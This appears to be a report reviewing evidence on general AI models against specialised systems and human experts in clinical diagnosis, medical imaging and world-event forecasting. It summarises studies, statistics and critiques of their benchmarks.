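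Eight weeks later, three doctors used the records of the 98 patients who had attended their appointments to establish a final diagnosis for each. AMIE's list included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases and put it first in 56%. Other doctors, who did not know the source of each plan, found no significant difference between AMIE and the patients' own clinicians in the quality of their diagnoses or in how safe and appropriate their plans were. The clinicians' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective. In *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) think this is partly because clinicians could examine patients and read their records, and knew how the clinic worked.

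The comparison is not fully independent, because the clinicians received AMIE's transcript and its list of possible diagnoses before the appointment. Some of their good ideas may have come from AMIE. The list may also have influenced the final diagnoses used to score AMIE, since 52 of the 98 were based on a clinician's judgement without a confirming test. AMIE's accuracy remained high in the 46 cases confirmed by a test.

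### AMIE on a video call

*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, August 2026) describes a version that can see and hear the patient. It runs on Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro and divides the work among three agents. The talker replies quickly but processes only the last five seconds of video. The perception agent analyzes a longer stretch and keeps a list of signs such as a cough. The planner updates the possible diagnoses and decides what to ask or examine next.

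Ten US primary care physicians and AMIE each handled 100 acted scenarios by video. Because AMIE had no visual avatar, the physicians had to keep their cameras off, although they could see the patient. AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 91% of cases, compared with 77% for the physicians. When any of the top three diagnoses counted, the scores were 98% and 90%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. AMIE also scored far higher for guiding patients through physical examinations (72% against 39%). The physicians often relied on questions alone, perhaps because they normally examine people in person.

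The added structure helped here. In short tests of single replies, the full system scored 59% and the talker alone scored 42%, and nearly all of the gain came from the perception agent. In longer simulated consultations, the scores were 87% and 71%, and most of the gain came from the planner. But the talker has very little computing time because it must answer within seconds. The other agents give the same family of general models more time and a longer view of the patient, so these gains are not evidence for specialised medical knowledge.

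The system still missed much that a doctor would look for. It scored 3% on detecting nystagmus (rapid involuntary eye movements), 24% on tremors and 29% on reading a patient's emotional state. With video, it examined patients better than a text version of AMIE did, but its diagnostic accuracy was about the same.

### MIRA: ordering tests in a hospital record

AMIE talks to patients and recommends actions. MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action) also carries out such actions in a simulated electronic health record. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) gave MIRA 11 tools for tasks such as ordering blood tests and scans, prescribing drugs, booking surgery and admitting patients. Together the tools offer more than 85,000 options.

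The cases came from 574 real emergency patients treated at Beth Israel Deaconess between 2008 and 2019. A second language model played each patient, using only the history in the doctor's notes. When MIRA ordered a test, the simulated record returned the patient's actual result. If the hospital had never done that test, the record returned nothing (Kather 2026, supplement to *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents*).

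Four board-certified physicians worked through 311 of the cases with the same simulated patient and the same access to tests. MIRA diagnosed 87.8% correctly and the physicians 78.1%. A second group of four residents and two board-certified physicians, a mix closer to the usual staffing of a German emergency department, diagnosed 71.1% correctly.

MIRA ordered 51% of the blood tests that the hospital had originally run, while the board-certified physicians ordered 28%. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield told Science Media Centre UK that this extra information could explain some of MIRA's advantage (the comment also appears in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management*, 2026). The physicians could have ordered the same tests, so this is more a difference in strategy than an unfair condition. Blood tests are fairly cheap, and MIRA did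 not order more scans than the physicians.

The choice of cases probably matters more. All of the patients had one of eight conditions, and Ferber and colleagues kept only those whose diagnosis on admission matched the one at discharge. This excluded patients who were misdiagnosed at first, and they are among those who most need a better diagnostician. MIRA correctly diagnosed 98.6% of the appendicitis cases but only 72.4% of the pneumonia cases. In a separate test of whether to admit patients, it recommended admission for everyone who needed it, but also for 30% of the patients with a blood clot in the lung who could have gone home.

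MIRA's planning tool uses o1-preview, a general reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. The comparison with physicians tested the complete system, so it cannot separate the model's contribution from that of the tools. The tools let the model order a blood test rather than only suggest one, and the lists of permitted codes stop MIRA from requesting a test that does not exist. The diagnosis still depends on how the model interprets the results. Developers can also replace the model and keep the rest of the system. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (2026), for example, adapts MIRA's framework to run entirely on local computers.

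### MAI-DxO: one model in several roles

Microsoft's MAI-DxO has a general model act as a panel of doctors. One role keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, and another picks the most informative tests. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth watches costs, and a fifth checks the panel's work for mistakes. The panel then decides whether to ask a question, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

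In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO in *Science*, and Microsoft AI gave the results in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

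The reference materials make this a fairer test than the one in Microsoft's 2025 preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. Physicians in that study scored 20% on the journal's cases, but they had to work without search engines or other outside help. Even with references, a generalist is at a disadvantage, because the journal chooses cases that are unusual and a generalist would normally refer many of the patients to a specialist.

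The emergency cases are therefore more relevant to everyday medicine. But physicians scored 47% on Microsoft's emergency cases and 78% on MIRA's. This gap suggests that human scores depend heavily on the choice of cases, the interface and the marking, so neither figure is a good estimate of how often emergency doctors are right at work.

The 2025 preprint also reports results for OpenAI's o3 working alone, which diagnosed 78.6% of the cases and spent about $7,850 per case on simulated tests and visits. With the panel of roles, it reached about 80% for roughly $2,400. A more expensive setting, which cost nearly as much as o3 alone, raised accuracy to 85.5%. Most of MAI-DxO's diagnostic ability therefore came from the general model. The panel mainly lowered the cost or, for nearly the same cost, added up to seven points of accuracy.

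### From simulated cases to patients' health

Nearly all of these results come from actors, simulated patients or old records. Catherine Pope, a medical sociologist at Oxford, raised this objection to the MIRA study and the three-visit AMIE study, telling Science Media Centre UK that simulation is some distance from the "messy, complex, human world of everyday healthcare". Real patients forget symptoms and mention the important one last, and some ignore the advice they receive. A more accurate diagnosis improves a patient's health only if it leads to treatment that works better.

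*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published by Bean and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, reports a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read medical scenarios and were asked what the problem might be and where to seek care. Some could use a language model, while a control group used whatever sources they normally would. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. These users often left out important details or did not pick the right suggestion from the model's answer.

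The study used general chatbots from 2024, and its participants were imagining an illness. AMIE is designed to ask for missing details, and its 90% result at Beth Israel Deaconess suggests it can get them from real patients. But the Beth Israel study had no control group, so it cannot show whether patients who talked to AMIE recovered faster or received better care than they would have without it.

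The evidence is better for models that assist clinicians. Nagda and colleagues cite a randomised study in which cardiologists handling complex cases made fewer clinically significant errors with AI assistance. The largest test in everyday practice took place at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Penda and OpenAI used GPT-4o, a general model, to build a tool that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. The clinician decides whether to act on the warning.

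*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), a study that OpenAI helped to run, compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool.

The effect on patients was much less clear. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, and chance could explain the difference. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so even a useful tool can prevent only a few bad outcomes. A trial would need follow-up data from about 24,000 patients in each group to detect a difference of this size reliably, and more if it assigned the tool to clinicians rather than to individual visits.

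## Medical imaging: single-purpose systems against general models

Narrow medical AI is most firmly established in imaging. Since the 1990s, US regulators have authorised programs that look for one thing in one kind of scan, and one such program has been tested in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women. General models that do well on written medical questions have done much worse at finding abnormalities in images, although they have improved quickly on some tests since late 2025.

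### How a single-purpose image reader works

Developers of a single-purpose system start with a question that has a fixed set of answers, such as whether a chest X-ray shows a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall that can make the lung collapse. They collect thousands of X-rays and have radiologists label each one, sometimes by outlining the trapped air pixel by pixel. They then train a neural network on the labeled X-rays to return a number between 0 and 1, high for X-rays that show a pneumothorax and low for the rest.

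The developers then set a threshold above which the software raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more cases, which raises sensitivity, but also flags more healthy people, which lowers specificity. The area under the curve (AUC) measures the network's performance across all possible thresholds. It is the probability that a random scan with the condition scores higher than a random scan without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Large-scale evaluation of multimodal large language models for pneumothorax detection* (2026) cites a dedicated network that reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on X-rays from several outside institutions. Like IDx-DR, such a network cannot report any other disease, even an obvious tumour.

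The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in its update of 4 September 2026, and about 76% of authorised devices are for radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Only 42 entries date from before 2016, while 335 date from 2025 alone. The true total is probably higher, since the FDA compiles the list mainly by searching its documents for AI-related terms.

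Authorisation is weak evidence that a device helps patients. About 97% of the devices on the list in 2023 were authorised through the 510(k) route, in which the maker must show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* describes a search for evidence on 1,357 cleared devices, which found that researchers had evaluated only three for outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

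### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence for a narrow system in routine use comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a trial within Sweden's national breast screening programme. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women aged 40 to 74 to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The software was ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). It scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*).

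Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with the software found 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, without a higher rate of false positives. But some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the trial's final analysis, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, counted interval cancers. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a screening found nothing, either before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. If the software was catching dangerous tumours early, there should have been fewer interval cancers.

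HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. This difference, which headlines called a 12% reduction, amounts to about 82 women against 93. With counts that small, the true effect could lie anywhere between roughly a 35% reduction and an 18% increase. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported screening was no worse than two radiologists, and it did. The software group also had 16% fewer invasive interval cancers and 27% fewer of the generally more aggressive subtypes, but those results are based on even fewer cases.

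A radiologist still looked at every mammogram in the trial. It showed that one narrow program can safely replace most second readings in a large screening programme while the first reader stays. No general model has comparable evidence in imaging, but the trial did not include one, so it cannot show which kind of system reads mammograms better.

### General models on hard cases

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari et al., 2025), published in September, tested five general models in August on 50 difficult cases. Each case was an X-ray, CT or MRI image with a single unambiguous diagnosis, which test-takers had to name without any patient history. An exact answer earned one point and a partly correct answer earned half a point. Four board-certified radiologists and four trainees took the same test. The team's November follow-up, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees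 on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, used the same cases and prompt.

| Reader | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Board-certified radiologists | 83% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, through the API (November 2025) | 57% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, through the web (November 2025) | 51% |
| Radiology trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |

The best score for a general model nearly doubled in three months. It is less certain that Gemini had overtaken the trainees, because the original study's overall figure for the trainees does not match its breakdown by type of scan. The breakdown gives them 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, which average 56% when weighted by the number of cases. If the breakdown is right and the total is wrong, Gemini was about level with the trainees through the API and slightly behind them through the web.

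A second version of the test has 200 cases and covers 16 models, including several from 2026. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* explains the new scoring, in which radiologists and models give a confidence level from 0 to 4 with each diagnosis. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

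The gap was much smaller on plain accuracy, where Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists. Most of the remaining gap therefore seems to come from models confidently stating wrong diagnoses. Several would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often. The open-weight models and those trained specifically for medicine did worse than the leading commercial models because they attempted nearly every case and were often wrong. Developers have since released newer general models, so these scores may understate how well current models perform.

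### Common findings on chest X-rays

RadLE's cases are unusual by design, but some general models have also failed on common hospital findings. *Large-scale evaluation of multimodal large language models for pneumothorax detection* tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on 10,675 chest X-rays, of which 2,379 showed a pneumothorax. The models had to mark a pneumothorax as present or absent. Their specificity was above 90%, but their sensitivity was 16% to 36% across small, medium and large pneumothoraxes, and even the best model missed nearly two thirds of the large ones.

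Gemini's overall accuracy was 79%, but 77.7% of the X-rays were negative, so a program that always answered "absent" would have come within two points of it. However, the test put the general models at a disadvantage, because a forced 1 or 0 gives no threshold to adjust, whereas a dedicated network's developers can lower theirs to catch more cases. All three models were also well behind the newest ones by the time the study appeared in February 2026.

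The nodule study that Kobe University researchers published in August 2026 is harder to interpret because it did not test leading chatbots. AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays* reports sensitivities from under 1% to 27% for six vision-language models. Only two of them, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-VL-8B, are general models, and both are small. The other four had medical or radiology training.

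The researchers used 247 X-rays, 154 with a single nodule averaging 17 millimetres across and 93 with none. Five models received a general request for a concise report, and CheXpert Plus received no prompt. Two radiologists then checked whether each report mentioned a nodule. The published percentages convert to these numbers of patients:

| Model | Nodules reported, of 154 | Nodules missed | False alarms, of 93 |
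|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | 42 | 112 | 27 |
| RadVLM | 17 | 137 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 12 | 142 | 11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 | 144 | 6 |
| MedGemma-4B | 8 | 146 | 0 |
| CheXpert Plus | 1 | 153 | 4 |

LLaVA-Rad had the highest sensitivity, but it reported a nodule in 27% of the patients who had one and in 29% of those who did not, so its reports gave no useful information about nodules. Of the 178 patients whose reports mentioned no nodule, 112 (63%) had one, almost the same share as in the whole group. GPT-4o-mini also did no better than chance. Every patient in whom RadVLM or MedGemma reported a nodule had one, but a report from either model that mentioned no nodule was no reassurance that the patient had none.

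A prompt that asked about nodules directly might have produced better results. The study shows that these six models are unsafe for the job, but it included no radiologists and no dedicated nodule detector, so it doesn't show how much better a single-purpose system would perform.

### Why scans are harder than text

General models reason much better about a scan when someone has described it in words. In a chest imaging study in *Radiology*, a model's accuracy rose from 27% to 76% when experts described the images for it, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026) found a similar gap between text and images in five models with public weights. They identified findings in written CT reports with AUCs of 0.93 to 0.99, but the best reached only 0.82 on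 a set of MRI scans.

Gemini 3 Pro scored 85.3% on Japan's radiology board exam, where radiologists score 65% to 83%, according to a summary by the vendor OwnYourAI. Without the images, it still scored 74.3%. A model can evidently answer much of the exam from the question text and its training, so a high score is weak evidence that it can read a scan. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) raises the same concern about X-ray benchmarks.

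Three-dimensional scans add another difficulty. A CT or MRI examination can contain hundreds of slices, and someone has to find the few that matter. RadM-Bench, introduced in *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), measures how much that selection helps. It has 360 public teaching cases in English and 360 routine cases from a Chinese hospital. Ten models from 2024 and 2025, among them o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each gave five ranked diagnoses. Two radiologists graded each diagnosis from 0 to 3 for completeness, and the score for a case was

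score = max(Wᵢ × Sᵢ),

where Sᵢ is the grade of the diagnosis in position i and the weight Wᵢ falls from 1.0 for the first position to 0.2 for the fifth. A complete diagnosis in second place would earn 0.8 × 3 = 2.4.

All ten models averaged below 1.5. Adding key images chosen by a radiologist raised every model's score by 20% to 139% over the patient history alone. When the researchers supplied the full scans as video instead, the eight models that could process every frame scored 5% to 31% lower than with the chosen images. The other two ran out of memory or exceeded their input limits. The eight models did worse with the full scans because they could not find the relevant parts, which the radiologist had selected for them in the easier version.

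The abnormality may also be tiny. In the pneumothorax dataset, half of the affected areas covered less than 1% of the image. A general model that compresses a whole X-ray into a limited number of tokens can lose details this small before it starts reasoning.

Training data is probably the deepest difference between medical imaging and medical text. Medical language models gained little from extra training on PubMed because general models had already been trained on much of it. Hospitals keep most of their scans private, so a web crawl cannot collect them. In *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, Hollon (2026) attributes general-purpose models' lack of imaging expertise to this missing data, and tests the idea by training a model on hospital scans.

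### Foundation models trained on medical images

Domain foundation models for medical images are broader than single-purpose networks but narrower than general chatbots. RETFound, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2023, learned to fill in hidden parts of 1.6 million unlabelled retinal photographs and scans. Developers can fine-tune it to detect a particular eye disease with far fewer labelled examples than a network trained from scratch would need.

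A digital slide of stained tissue can contain billions of pixels, so pathology models learn from small square patches, and a second, smaller network combines the patches into a result for the whole slide. In 2024, Chen and colleagues described UNI, a network pretrained on more than 100 million patches from over 100,000 slides. They used this one network for 34 tasks, such as classifying cancers, each of which would once have needed its own network.

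These models compete with general image encoders, which are networks that turn any picture into embeddings. Meta's DINOv3, from 2025, was trained on about 1.7 billion images posted online. During training, two copies of the network receive different crops of the same picture, and one copy is adjusted to match the other's output, so DINOv3 too needs no labels. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) found that it beat some medical models on several tasks, although it was trained only on everyday pictures. It did poorly on pathology slides, electron microscopy and PET scans, which look nothing like everyday photographs. Hou and colleagues (2025) found that DINOv2, the previous version, detected diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs better than RETFound, while RETFound was better at predicting heart failure and stroke from them.

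The newest radiology-specific models also answer in words. Hollon's Neuro-VL is a vision-language model trained on nearly a million brain and nerve imaging studies from routine care. It reads complete examinations, compares them with earlier ones and discusses the findings. Hollon reports that it outperformed leading general-purpose models and specialised medical models in diagnosing, locating and describing abnormalities, on both the developers' own hospital data and international data. It was also less easily misled by false clinical assumptions than leading models from OpenAI and Google. According to GMJ News' *Generalist AI Models Trained on Routine Hospital Imaging Improve Neurological Diagnosis* (2026), a separate report in *Nature Medicine* found that routine hospital scans were a better basis for training than curated research datasets.

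The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) compares a radiology model from the Australian company Harrison.ai with other systems on mock versions of the exam that UK radiologists must pass. Harrison.ai's model was the only one to meet the passing standard. None of the general-purpose models passed a single exam sheet, and neither did Google's MedGemma. The company ran the test itself and estimated some of the pass marks, so an independent repeat would be stronger evidence, but the result agrees with Neuro-VL's. MedGemma's failure suggests that a small amount of medical tuning cannot replace training on a very large number of scans.

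The largest evaluation, from another developer, is Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency*, which covers 237,905 CT and X-ray examinations that radiologists had already read without AI. The company's models found additional abnormalities for all 50 conditions tested, and panels of radiologists who did not know the source of each finding confirmed these findings. Detection rose by about 40% on average. That figure doesn't account for abnormalities the models missed, so it supports using them alongside a radiologist more than in place of one. The evidence for all these models is still limited to accuracy on stored scans, whereas MASAI followed women for two years.

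### What a broad model is authorised to do

At least one imaging foundation model has reached the market. The FDA first cleared a tool built on CARE, Aidoc's foundation model, to flag rib fractures. In January 2026 it cleared a wider version that checks abdominal CT scans for 14 urgent conditions and moves suspicious scans up the radiologist's queue. For the 11 newly cleared conditions, sensitivity averaged 97% and specificity 98%, according to AuntMinnie's *Aidoc secures new FDA clearance for CT triage system*.

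HLTH (2026) reports Aidoc's claim that the model produces about a tenth as many false alerts as traditional single-condition tools. False alerts matter more as the number of conditions grows. If a system checks for 11 conditions with a specificity of 98% for each, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alert on a healthy scan is 1 − 0.98¹¹, or about 20%. With a specificity of 90%, it would be 69%. A hospital that bought a separate tool for every disease would get alerts on most of its normal scans.

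CARE is a broad model, but the product built on it is cleared only for a list of named conditions on one type of scan. The software can't legally report on anything else, even if the underlying network has learned to recognize it.

*How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (2025) reviewed 1,016 authorisations up to the end of 2024 and found none that involved a language model. The FDA has added 516 devices with later decision dates, but its list does not mark which of them contain language models, so neither source shows whether any had been authorised by late 2026. Products that draft whole reports are still in testing. The chest X-ray model from Mosaic's AI lab, Cognita, received the FDA's Breakthrough Device designation in March 2026, which speeds up a review but does not permit sale. Mosaic still described its models as investigational in November.

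General models are difficult to review partly because regulators usually check whether a device works for its intended use, and a model that accepts any question about any image is hard to confine to one use. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA asked for comments on other approaches in August 2026. One is to assess generative AI similarly to how physicians are examined and credentialed. Under another, the FDA would accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

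## Language models that forecast world events

General models compete with older software in driving and medicine, but mainly with people in forecasting elections, wars and court rulings, because few such events have enough close precedents to train a dedicated program. Temperatures, sales and other quantities with long numerical records do have their own forecasting models. The usual human standard is the superforecaster, someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Another standard is the price on a prediction market, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as an estimate of the event's probability.

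### Scoring a probability

A Brier score is the average of the squared errors in a set of probability forecasts, and lower is better. Suppose someone gives three events probabilities of 90%, 30% and 60%, and only the first and third happen. The errors are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, and their squares are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.16, so the Brier score is about 0.087.

The score rewards honesty. Someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance, but reports the probability f, expects to score

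0.7(1 − f)² + 0.3f².

The expected score is lowest at f = 0.7, where it equals 0.21. Reporting 100% would raise it to 0.30. Even a perfect judge of probabilities can't expect to score zero, because the best possible expected score for an event with true probability p is p(1 − p). The only way to reduce it further is to find new information.

### From a question to a forecast

Cassi, an AI forecasting company, has described its system in more detail than most of its competitors. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, published in January 2026, give the steps:

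1. A language model breaks the question into sub-questions and writes search queries.
2. A search service finds current web pages, and the system filters out those that are irrelevant or out of date.
3. Several models forecast from what remains. The January version used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.
4. Another model analyses their reasoning and produces a final probability.
5. If the question comes from a prediction platform, the system compares its answer with the market price. When the two differ widely, a model reviews the forecast and can change it.

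The fifth step alone improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01. General-purpose models do the forecasting in this system, and Cassi supplies the scaffold.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a similar system with two refinements. Its search is agentic, which means that the model reads what one search found before it decides what to look for next. At the end, a statistical formula corrects the model's habitual over- or underconfidence. The formula, called Platt scaling, is

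ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a ln(p / (1 − p)) + b,

where p is the original forecast, p′ is the corrected one, and developers choose a and b to fit past results. With a = 1.5 and b = 0, for example, a forecast of 80% becomes 89%. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting website that also runs contests for AI systems, found that this correction improved the Brier scores of its 2025 entrants by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Cassi leaves it out, having found that current models are already well calibrated.

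The AI company xAI used a much shorter procedure than Cassi. It gave a preview of its Grok 4.20 model the question and tools for searching the web, searching the social network X and running code, then averaged eight forecasts. In January, the two procedures tied for second place on ForecastBench, behind the superforecasters.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a public benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Every two weeks it releases questions about events that have not happened yet, so a model cannot have seen the answers in training. Half are market questions from four platforms where people already forecast or trade. A program generates the other half, called dataset questions, from public databases. One template produces questions about whether protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date.

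The human scores come from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public answered questions from a set of 200. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, report these Brier scores, where the human figures are for each group's median forecast:

| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
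| General public | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown market prices | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not shown prices | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

The best AI entry was therefore about as accurate as the public, and only with the help of other people's forecasts.

Later entrants answered different questions, so the Forecasting Research Institute adjusts scores for difficulty. On the adjusted scale, where lower is better, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.117 and the Grok preview, run a year later, scored 0.102. Superforecasters still led the Grok preview by 0.017. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend and expected AI to catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. Expert guesses had varied even more. When the institute updated the benchmark in October 2025, it contrasted the statistician Nate Silver's estimate of 10 to 15 years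 with the economist Tyler Cowen's estimate of one or two.

Cowen was much closer. On 16 July 2026 the organisers announced the result in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. They tested the hypothesis that each leading system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. None of these results can establish equality, and the scores are so uncertain that a modest human lead would be hard to detect.

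Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, the first time an AI system had done so. The institute gives this more weight than success on dataset questions, which mostly reward looking up past figures and calculating how often something happens. Market questions more often concern one-off events.

### A human baseline from 2024

A week later, Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute had compared constantly improving AI systems with a single set of human forecasts from two years earlier. Humans and current AI systems have not answered the same questions, so the result depends on the adjustment for question difficulty. The institute acknowledges that this extrapolation becomes less reliable with time.

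Good Judgment also says that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although research shows that they do better in teams. According to Karger and colleagues, they did work alone for about half of the nine-day exercise, but could then see and discuss each other's forecasts. Each question received about eight forecasts. A basic Good Judgment project uses at least 16 superforecasters, who can also update their forecasts as news arrives, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. However, the median of even eight people's forecasts usually beats most of them individually, so the benchmark set a higher standard than one superforecaster working alone.

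Some market questions also resemble dataset questions. One of Good Judgment's examples is whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a model can approach using climate data.

The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. This would remove the objection about age, but not the one about teamwork unless the design also changed.

### How much did the models add to the market price?

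Entrants receive the market price with each market question, so a model can score well by copying that price. In an earlier round, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 submitted the exact price for 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts correlated with the prices at 0.994.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis with public code, measured how common this weakness was. Of 527 entries with enough resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the chance that some of the 527 tests would succeed by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, with Brier scores 0.022 and 0.017 better than the market's.

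The scores use the market price on the day forecasts were due. This is a slightly harsher test than the one Dominus describes, a comparison with the price entrants were given, which was ten days older. The main finding still holds, because 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, about three quarters, did no better than Dominus estimates an entrant would by copying the older price.

However, many of those entries are old or weak models, and the institute's own test runs have no access to news. ForecastBench now reports scores from 0 to 100, calculated as 100 × (1 − √Brier), so a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. The institute's runs had a median score of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but simply copying the price would have scored 70.9.

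The AIA system did worse than market prices on a set of heavily traded questions, but averaging its forecasts with the prices gave better results than the prices alone, which suggests that it captured information the market had missed. A Financial Times comparison of an AI forecaster with the market and superforecasters on US interest rate decisions was less favourable to AI. According to Good Judgment, the AI matched the market only because it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, the market was in the low 90s, and the AI dropped below 90% before coming into line. The Fed cut rates, but one decision is weak evidence that the superforecasters had better judgement.

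AI systems have had mixed results when betting and trading. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the startup FutureSearch gained 6% in about three months on a $100,000 portfolio of prediction-market bets, and that a developer at a rival, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. People hear about winners like these more often than about losers. In Alpha Arena, a set of stock-trading contests described in Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*, eight general models traded with $10,000 each in four competitions. They made a profit in 6 of the 32 results and lost about a third of the money overall. A good forecaster can still lose money because trading also requires deciding when to bet and how much.

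### Metaculus: professionals against bots

Metaculus's contests avoid relying on an old human baseline by having people and AI systems ("bots") answer some of the same questions during the same season. The people are ten of the site's most accurate forecasters, called Pros. They have three days for each question and can discuss it with each other, while bots have an hour and a half and can't see the Pros' answers. Metaculus chooses the ten best bots by their results on other questions and combines their forecasts, usually by taking the median.

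For a yes-or-no question, the score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability).

If an event happens after the bots said 70% and the Pros 80%, the bots score about −13.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
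| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The last interval is calculated from the two-sided p-value of 0.935 that Wilson (2026) gives for the latest season in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower, in relative terms, than the Pros did. At −0.26, the difference is about a quarter of one percent. The improvement since mid-2025 is far too large to be noise, but the change from spring to summer could be noise (p = 0.784), and the true difference between the bots and the Pros could still favour either side by several points.

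Individual Pros kept a clearer lead. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, according to Metaculus, and four did in summer. In July, Good Judgment had praised these contests for keeping their human benchmark fresh and noted that the Pros had always won by a large margin. They did so in the seasons up to mid-2025, but not in the two since.

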